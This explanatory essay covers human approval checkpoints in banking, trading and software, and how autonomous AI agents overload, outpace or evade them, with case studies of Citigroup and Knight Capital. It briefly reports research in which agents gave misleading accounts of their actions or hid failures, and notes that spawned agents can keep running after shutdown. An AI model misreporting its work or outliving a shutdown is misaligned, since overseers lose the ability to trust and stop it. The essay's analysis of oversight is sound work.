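# Human approval requirements in finance and software, and how autonomous AI agents strain them

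## What a human checkpoint does and why agents strain it

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a named person must approve, check or be able to stop an action. Banks place one before a large payment leaves an account. Brokerage firms hold supervisors responsible for the people who trade for customers, and many software companies want a second programmer to read new code before it reaches the systems their customers use. Financial regulation and change management (the procedure for approving alterations to running computer systems) both rely on such checkpoints. They took shape when people did the work before and after each checkpoint, so work arrived at roughly the speed people could produce it. AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, without instructions for each step, are not limited to that speed.

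### Forms and jobs

Checkpoints differ mainly in when the person acts. Prior approval blocks an action until someone agrees to it, as when a credit officer signs off a loan or a manager authorises a change to a live system. Maker-checker, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, adds the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not approve it, so one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. This is a form of segregation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. In supervisory review, someone has an ongoing duty to check other people's work, usually a selection of it, and follow up whatever looks wrong. Review after the event, such as an audit of last month's payments, comes too late to prevent an action but can uncover it and sometimes reverse it. With a power to stop, the process runs without approval, but a person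 can halt it, for example with a kill switch.

People who write about AI use different terms for the same arrangements. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI scientists from several countries, adds batch review and oversight in which another AI system helps the reviewer.

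A human checkpoint can do four jobs. It catches errors. It prevents one party from acting alone, which helps even if the checker never finds a mistake, because a clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice. It makes a person responsible for the decision. It also records who agreed to what, and when. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) divides the roles more finely. It distinguishes between correcting errors, correcting bias and correcting decisions that do not fit the situation. Besides accountability, it lists resilience roles (keeping things going when the machine fails), justificatory roles (giving reasons for a decision) and dignitary roles (treating the person affected with respect). For payments, trades and code, the four jobs cover most of what the rules are meant to achieve.

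One signature can do all four, but it can also do some without the others. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on how to build software around agents, breaks a review into steps: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Software can complete all of these steps even if the reviewer reads nothing. A person who signs without reading still creates a record and carries the responsibility. But the checkpoint can no longer catch errors, it loses most of its power to prevent a party from acting alone, and nothing in the record shows either loss.

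### Why the rules name a person

Enforcement needs a person to hold accountable. A financial regulator can question someone about what they knew and when, fine them, and bar them from the industry. It can also fine the firm, but the firm's owners bear that cost, and the employee who let a bad transaction through may feel little of it. The threat of a personal penalty also gives the person at the checkpoint a motive to refuse bad transactions.

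None of this carries over to software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for Australia's industry department, considers whether a firm might assess an agent like an apprentice, by accumulating evidence of its work over time. It concedes that the accountability would not be equivalent, since an AI "is not sanctionable". A firm can switch an agent off or remove its permissions to fix a problem, but this deters nobody unless some person stands to lose by it. The study recommends tying each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

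Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also leaves responsibility with the people who deploy the system. In its AI Live Testing programme, firms deploy AI systems in controlled live markets while working with the regulator's staff. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's website, stresses that the programme gives no approval or sign-off and that firms remain responsible for identifying and reducing the risks.

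Naming a responsible person is easy, however, and can put the blame in the wrong place. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that agents diffuse accountability because many parties are involved in them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case at PwC Singapore, a professional services firm that uses three cooperating agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for whether the use is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development group builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use a draft review and approve it. If a false figure gets through, a staff member will have given the final approval, although the fault may lie in a data source that somebody else connected. A regulator who punished only that person would enforce a rule without making the next false figure less likely.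 Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine, rather than "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

### What a working checkpoint needs

A person at a checkpoint needs information about the action, the competence to judge it, time to do so, authority to refuse, and a reason to say no. Much of this list is widely accepted. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, argues that approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change the outcome.

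The European Union's AI Act turns several of the same conditions into duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement applies the four-eyes principle to a machine's output, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

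Each condition, including information, is harder to meet than it sounds. IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short and clear and to spare the reviewer long logs. It describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains a complicated command and its side effects in plain language before the user approves it. This surely helps, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation depends on its being true, and if the agent wrote it, the checker is relying on the maker's account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what drove their actions or concealed failures in their reports.

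People lose skills they don't use. Mitchell and her co-authors take up what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The paper even claims that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and users' own reports, so the size of the effect for people who supervise agents remains uncertain. Other people lack the skills from the start because they use agents for work they never learned to do. Someone who has an agent write a program from a description in ordinary English may be unable to tell whether the program is sound.

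As for authority, Reid and colleagues warn of reviewers who can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. They want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken full effect.

A checker needs a reason to say no. Neither the risk analysis nor Article 14 includes this condition, and it may be the first to fail with agents. In theory, a checker in a bank's payments department gains nothing when a colleague's payment goes through. An agent's user does gain from approving its actions because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the same person pursues a goal with the agent and gives it permission to act. Each approval therefore brings the user closer to the goal, and each refusal sets them back.

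Three terms describe what happens when these conditions are not met. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. Rubber-stamping is approval without a real assessment.

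Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside. IMDA suggests that firms watch for reviewers who answer very quickly and rarely reject or change anything. But a careful reviewer of an excellent agent would also reject few requests. A better test, from Reid and colleagues, is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers find.

### What an agent is

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, as IMDA acknowledges, but the term usually means a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model produces a plan, the software around it carries out the next step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

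Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice, looks up the order, finds that the amounts differ, searches the correspondence for an explanation and enters a payment. Nobody specified these steps beforehand, and the next invoice may lead to different ones. Ordinary payment software follows a fixed routine, which someone can test and sign off before use. Nobody can list in advance all the actions an agent with broad scope might take. According to Reid and colleagues, many such systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise.

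Firms that go ahead must check the agent while it runs. According to the OECD post, the common response to the limits of testing is a retreat to human control, which the post calls a limited way to verify everything a model might do. Firms therefore rely more on the human checkpoint as its task gets harder.

How much of the burden depends on two properties that IMDA keeps separate. An agent's action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can choose its own steps, and this depends partly on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement:

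- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The two work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The agent operates without approval, and someone may audit its actions afterwards.

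Many agents in use still work under close human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The strain therefore falls hardest on firms that want agents to run longer without intervention, and much of the commercial case for agents depends on their doing so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can cost enough to undermine the point of an autonomous system.

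### Speed, scale and asynchrony

Agents strain a checkpoint in three ways, which often occur together but need different remedies. Adding reviewers helps when there is too little time to read everything, but it doesn't prevent harm that is done within a second. A mandatory delay gives a person the chance to react, but only if someone is on duty.

Speed is a problem when an action becomes irreversible before a person has time to notice it, understand it and intervene. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before anything comes of it, whereas an agent acts on other systems directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this leaves people fewer chances to intervene. It calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but also states that having a human in the loop is "often impractical", partly because some decisions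 happen too quickly.

When an agent must wait for approval, it cannot act before the person responds, however fast it works. Its speed is a problem when it acts without waiting and a person only monitors it. *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether kill switches and rollbacks will always work for agents. A kill switch prevents further actions but does not undo those already taken. A rollback requires an earlier state to return to, such as a recent backup of a database. It cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential file already sent to a stranger.

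Agents strain human review when they produce more actions than reviewers can read. Suppose that five reviewers each need five minutes to check an item properly, so together they can check 60 items an hour, but agents submit 200. If the reviewers check every item properly, the backlog grows by 140 items an hour and reaches 1,120 after an eight-hour day, which is nearly 19 hours of work for the whole team. They can avoid a backlog by spending only 1.5 minutes on each item, or by checking 30 per cent of items properly and approving the other 70 per cent unread.

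In general, *n* reviewers who spend *t* minutes on each item can review *C* = 60*n*/*t* items an hour. If *A* items arrive each hour and *A* exceeds *C*, the backlog grows by *A* − *C* items an hour, reviewers cut their time on each item to 60*n*/*A* minutes, a share 1 − *C*/*A* of the items goes unread, or some mixture of these happens. In the example, seventeen reviewers could keep up until someone started more agents.

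A firm can count its backlog and, if it keeps honest records, its unread items, but it cannot detect hurried reading this way, because the queue is empty and every item has been approved. Reid and colleagues therefore say that "oversight saturation" can set in long before any particular failure gets through. They propose that firms set a maximum load for each reviewer and measure the time spent on each item, the age of the queue and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers.

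One way to reduce the load is to send people only some of the items, but how many they must see can depend on small differences between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a result from READY, a work that measures the burden of oversight. Two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their output to reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, which few banks would accept for payments. As an illustration, applying those shares to the 200 items in the example gives about 78 and 59 items an hour. The five reviewers could just keep up with the second system but would fall behind by 18 items an hour with the first.

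*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it impossible for people to approve each action as chains of actions grow longer, and would let firms relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of requests, but automation bias complicates it, because the good record that justifies fewer approvals also leads reviewers to stop looking closely at the requests that remain.

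Asynchrony is a problem when the agent works while the responsible person is absent, even if the agent is slow and handles only one payment. If a payment at three in the morning needs prior approval, the request waits until somebody wakes up, and the delay tempts people to give permission in advance. In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for a session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Whoever grants either approval agrees to later actions that they may never see. Where the safeguard is a person who monitors the agent, there is no safeguard while that person is away, so IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable.

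When the person comes back, they have to work out what happened. This can be laborious with several agents, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread across many exchanges and, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single log contains all of it. They suggest that firms test reviewers on finished work by asking them to reconstruct what the agents did and where someone could have intervened. Some work may also still be in progress, because an agent can start other agents that may keep running unseen after someone shuts down the first. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that reaches every subordinate agent, and a limit on how long each agent can run in case the signal fails.

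## Two Citigroup errors that human approval did not stop

Human approval checks failed well before AI agents arrived, even when people had time to read what they approved. Two errors at Citigroup, an American banking group, are among the best documented examples. A court and two regulators later reconstructed them almost minute by minute. In August 2020, three people approved a transfer that sent lenders about 894 million dollars by mistake. In May 2022, a trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings at once and began to sell shares worth 189 billion dollars instead of 58 million.

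### The Revlon payment

Revlon, a cosmetics company, borrowed 1.8 billion dollars from a large group of lenders in 2016. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020, three years before the loan fell due, five lenders were exchanging their shares of it for shares of a newer loan, and Revlon had to pay them the interest that had built up. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders, about 7.8 million dollars in total. Citibank paid out the principal (the borrowed sum itself) as well, by mistake. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), an opinion of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, gives a full account of how this happened.

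Citibank processed the loan with a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to make the interest payment, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay every lender's interest, while staff diverted the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. By default, Flexcube would wire the principal out as well. According to Citibank's manual, employees had to override this by setting three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the wash account.

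The transaction needed "six-eye" approval, which adds a third person to maker-checker. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian company, and handled only Citibank's business. The final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three wrongly believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

The maker set only that field and told the checker by email that the principal would go to the wash account. The checker reviewed the transaction, agreed, and asked the manager for final approval, repeating where the principal would go. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning didn't include an amount or specify whether the funds were interest, principal or both. He wanted the interest to leave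 the bank, so he clicked yes. That evening the maker sent him screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid, but the maker thought the larger figure was the transfer to the wash account.

### Why three approvals were worth little more than one

Each extra checker makes an undetected error much less likely if the checkers' misses are unrelated, but not if they share a false belief that hides the error. Suppose that each of three checkers misses one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only one error in 1,000. If they also share such a belief in 2 per cent of cases, the chance that an error gets through rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 21 in 1,000. A fourth checker with the same belief lowers it only to about 20 in 1,000.

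In general, if each of *n* checkers has a chance *p* of missing an error, and the chance that they share a false belief is *s*, the chance that they all miss the error is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ. Adding more checkers can never bring this below *s*.

The three men at Citibank missed the error because each judged the transaction by the same mistaken idea of how Flexcube worked that had caused it. An independent check needed a different source of information, such as the manual or the total about to leave the bank. Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest, so anyone who compared the $7.8 million coming in with the roughly $902 million going out would have seen the problem. Reviewers who all rely on one AI agent's explanation of its work would be in much the same position.

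Citibank did not compare incoming and outgoing money until the next day. At about nine that morning, the checker who had clicked yes began a routine reconciliation, in which staff match the previous day's debits and credits. This time he was looking at the money that had actually moved, and he quickly found the discrepancy. The misunderstanding still lasted for some hours. The manager suspected a technical fault and warned his team that the wash account selection did not work, before he learned that staff had left two fields unset.

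The procedure served some of the other purposes of a checkpoint. It required more than one person to send the money, and the emails recorded who had agreed to what and when. But nobody was trying to steal that evening, and Citibank needed someone to catch an error.

### Getting the money back

Citibank began asking for the principal back at about 2:25 pm on 12 August. Some lenders returned about 385 million dollars, but ten firms that managed the loan for 126 other lenders refused to return about 500 million. They had a clear reason to refuse, because shares of the loan were trading at 20 to 30 per cent of their face value and Citibank had just repaid the lenders in full.

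New York law generally requires people to return a mistaken payment. An exception called discharge for value can protect a creditor who receives money that a debtor owes them. After a trial, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in 2021 that the exception applied. Revlon owed the lenders exactly what they had received, they had not induced the payment by misrepresentation, and in his view they had no notice of the mistake.

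The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 and sent the case back to the lower court. It held that the firms did have notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, so the exception did not protect them. The conditions Furman applied did not include how carefully Citibank had checked the payment. The bank's chance of recovering its money depended on what the recipients knew and were owed, and it took two years of litigation to win on that point, so a payment like this is reversible only in a loose sense.

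American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automation. Automation would have helped if it had let staff pay interest without processing the payment as if Revlon were repaying the loan. But the software had also sent the principal out of the bank by default, so the benefit of automation depends on what the software does when people misunderstand it.

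### The basket trade

The second error happened at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the group's London trading company. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated it, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the firm took on a client's trade in futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell 58 million dollars of continental European shares in a basket, which is a single instruction covering many stocks. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Because a unit cost more than 7,600 dollars, this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth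 444 billion dollars.

The trader checked the size, but looked at only one field, which normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings. The PRA counted 65 from hard limits, which the trader could not override, and 646 soft warnings. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading everything would have taken 40 screens. A soft warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. It applied only above 100 million dollars, so the intended order would not have triggered it, and its appearance was a clue that something was wrong. But the lack of market data had affected this safeguard too,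 and the trader would have read only that the system could not find the total. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

One more box appeared, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed how many orders remained after the hard limits had removed some, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

From there the orders went to a trading algorithm, which divided them into small pieces for sale over the rest of the day. The FCA traced what became of the basket:

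| Stage | Stock orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | 444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system block | 58 | 248 billion |
| The trading system rejects, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | 7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | 242 | 163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | 24.6 billion |

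The values are rounded and do not add up exactly. The algorithm had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars by the time of the cancellation, including parts of many orders that the controls later suspended. This was about 0.3 per cent of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of continental European shares fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost 48 million dollars.

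### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The firm also had people on the loop, but the team that normally monitored its own traders' orders was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, it handed the task to a desk that usually handled clients' orders. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 that desk received 284 alerts, each about an order above 25 million dollars, and it escalated none of them. While the market fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why.

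A second team monitored for disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the error partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a negative exposure of 800 million dollars, which was growing quickly, instead of the expected positive exposure of 1.075 billion. The trader returned to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

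Trading had lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds, at an average of about 100 million dollars a minute. It had continued for three and a half minutes after the trader saw that something was wrong. Being able to stop the algorithm helped because it was selling slowly. Its schedule was meant to follow the usual volume of trading over a day, and it happened to give people time to intervene.

### Hard limits and soft warnings

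The firm applied both hard limits and soft warnings to the same basket. The hard limits stopped 248 billion dollars of orders that the trader was ready to send, but the soft warnings did not stop any.

The FCA faulted the design of the pop-up, which mixed both kinds of alert and let traders override the soft ones without reading them. It reasonably argued that good pop-ups make traders pause and reflect. But better design might not have been enough, because the trader also clicked through the confirmation box, which was short and contained the decisive number. By then the trader had already checked the size and probably thought the matter settled. A soft warning relies on the person who made a mistake to catch it. All the warnings came within one order, so this failure did not require the long exposure that can cause approval fatigue with AI agents.

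A hard limit works only if someone has set it at a sensible level. The firm's hard limit was $2 billion for each stock. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders were below the limit. The average in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. The desk also traded larger amounts than that, but the limit still left a great deal of room for error.

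The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, a control similar to those that the US market access rule requires of brokers. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Both regulators called such a limit the primary preventive control for this type of error, and the FCA concluded that it would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added one in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the trade, having already cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

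Controls also become less effective when nobody reviews them. One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. The PRA found a related problem in another of the firm's systems. Traders changed a maximum order size 985 times in about a year without the approval that the firm's policy required, which made the limit closer to a soft warning.

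Hard limits can also cause problems, which is one reason firms keep soft warnings. In May 2018 the same firm had to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares at the same closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of 20 million euros. Staff divided the purchase in two and got the first part through, but they did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The firm had bought two million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and it lost 2.7 million dollars when the price fell back. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it stopped a legitimate trade that staff then had to repair in a hurry.

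In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm 27.8 million pounds and the PRA fined it 33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the PRA's action as its first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules. Both regulators fined the firm, although one trader's mistake was the immediate cause. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also faulted the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order from one to the next.

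### The errors that nobody hears about

Neither case shows how often human approval works, because courts and regulators write about payments that went out and trades that reached the market. When a checker sends back a payment with an extra zero and the maker corrects it, the only record may be in the bank's own log, and a theft that maker-checker deters leaves no record.

Outsiders cannot calculate the share of errors that checkers catch, because the only errors they see are some of the ones that were missed. Suppose a bank's checkers miss ten errors a year. They stop 99 per cent of errors if they catch 990 and half if they catch ten, but the public record would look the same in both cases. Citigroup may also be unrepresentative, given the warnings that its London company had received.

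Internal audits do little to fill this gap. In June 2018 the firm's auditors reported on 19 controls, 16 of them manual, in the business that included the trader's desk. They judged four badly designed but found all 19 to be operating effectively, and rated overall control effectiveness at 79 per cent. Such a rating reflects whether controls are well designed and run as intended, not the share of errors they stop. Planting known errors among real payments, as Reid and colleagues propose for the work of AI agents, would let a bank count how many its controls catch and how many they miss.

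## Stock trading: automatic limits in place of approval for each order

The Citigroup trader in London could look at the basket before sending it, but much of the trading on stock exchanges comes from algorithms that send orders within thousandths or even millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. American and European regulators therefore require automatic checks of every order against limits. People still set the limits, approve the programs and decide when to stop one that goes wrong.

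### The market access rule

Only an exchange's members, mostly brokers and dealers, can send it orders directly. By 2010 many American brokers were lending this access to hedge funds and other large customers, who traded under the broker's identification code. Some of these orders bypassed the broker's systems and reached the exchange without any check, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. Customers liked the speed, but the broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, including trades it knew nothing about.

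The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the rule, calculates how much a malfunctioning algorithm could order if nobody noticed the problem for two minutes. Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 a second, an algorithm that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each would place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, in that time.

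The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires two kinds of financial check before an order enters the market. The first compares running totals with thresholds the broker set in advance. Each customer has a credit threshold, and the broker has a capital threshold. Suppose a customer has a threshold of $50 million and has already used $48 million. The system accepts an order for $1 million, then rejects one for $3 million, even if that order is sensible.

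The second check is meant to catch mistakes. The system must reject orders whose price or size falls outside set parameters, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. An order with a mistyped price can fail this check even if the customer has plenty of credit left, while a long run of ordinary orders might pass it and still exceed the credit threshold.

Other controls block orders that would break a legal requirement, such as a ban on trading a particular security, and keep unauthorised people off the trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, so people still review trades after they happen.

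All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The one exception is that a broker can assign some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the ultimate customer better. The first broker must investigate thoroughly beforehand and have a written contract, and it remains responsible. It cannot assign the credit, capital and error checks.

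The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. A named person therefore still signs, but the signature covers the whole system for a year instead of a single order.

The rule does not specify numerical limits. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and controls that are "reasonably designed". Each firm can therefore fit its limits to its business, but it could also set one as loose as the limit at Citigroup's London desk. The SEC estimated that compliance would initially cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $114 million. Less than two years after the release, one broker without the required controls lost four times that amount in one morning.

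### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to a routing program called SMARS. The program took a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent.

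SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When it was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

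The first signs appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about 3.5 billion dollars' worth of 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of 74 others. It lost over 460 million dollars on these positions. The trading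 also affected other investors, as prices moved by over 10 per cent in 37 stocks where Knight made more than half of the trades.

Knight did have people on the loop, and senior staff saw when the market opened that a large position was building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

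They left SMARS connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the flag then started Power Peg there too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year, although the SEC had delayed some of its requirements until November 2011. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The firm knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

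Knight missed the gap because its reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The firm did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011 could have prompted that question. One of Knight's desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system without broadly reconsidering how it prevented erroneous orders elsewhere.

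The chief executive's signature did not help either. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls did comply, and he did not notice this drafting error. Eight senior employees had already signed a report to him with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied. As with Citibank's three approvals of the Revlon payment, the extra signatures did little because everyone who signed held the same false belief.

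Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A second person would have had days to make that check, whereas the staff watching the positions on 1 August had only minutes because losses mounted at machine speed.

### The bound on loss

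A simple formula shows how much speed matters once a process has gone wrong. If the process loses at most *r* dollars a minute and stops after *T* minutes, the total loss *L* satisfies

*L* ≤ *r* × *T*.

Knight lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes, an average of about 10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about 51 million dollars.

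*T* includes the time to notice a problem, the time to decide what to do and the time for the stop to take effect. Knight's senior staff noticed the positions at the opening, so faster detection during trading would have helped little. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes searching for the cause while SMARS kept running. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have shortened *T* far more, but it would also have interrupted customers' trading needlessly at times.

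An automatic limit on the position works differently. If the firm loses a share *f* of whatever position it builds up, and the system blocks every order that would take the position above *E* dollars, then

*L* ≤ *f* × *E*.

The formula does not include time, so the bound holds even if nobody is watching. Knight's purchases and short sales totalled $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7 per cent of that. The table applies these figures to different ways of stopping SMARS, assuming the position and the loss grew at a constant rate.

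| What stops SMARS | Time until it stops | Position in dollars | Loss in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff, as happened | 45 minutes | 6.65 billion | 460 million |
| Staff, after ten minutes | 10 minutes | 1.48 billion | 102 million |
| Staff, after one minute | 1 minute | 148 million | 10 million |
| A limit of 100 million dollars | 41 seconds | 100 million | 7 million |
| The 33 Account's limit of 2 million | 0.8 seconds | 2 million | 140,000 |

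These estimates are rough because the position did not grow at a constant rate. Knight made matters worse by removing the good code, so the later minutes may have cost more than the earlier ones, and an early stop might have saved even more than the table shows. The last row is probably too optimistic, because the 33 Account also held positions from ordinary business, and a firm that blocked all orders at two million dollars might often have stopped legitimate trading. The 100 million dollar limit is only an illustration, but it is 50 times as high as Knight's and would still have prevented more than 98 per cent of the loss.

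The limit must also count orders that are still waiting at an exchange. Otherwise a program with a small position can send a large batch of orders, and the resulting trades will take it past the limit. The SEC criticised Knight's position limits for ignoring outstanding orders.

### The European rules

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading under a law called MiFID II. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), later numbered 2017/589, contains the details. Much of it overlaps with the American rule, but it gives more attention to how firms develop and introduce trading software.

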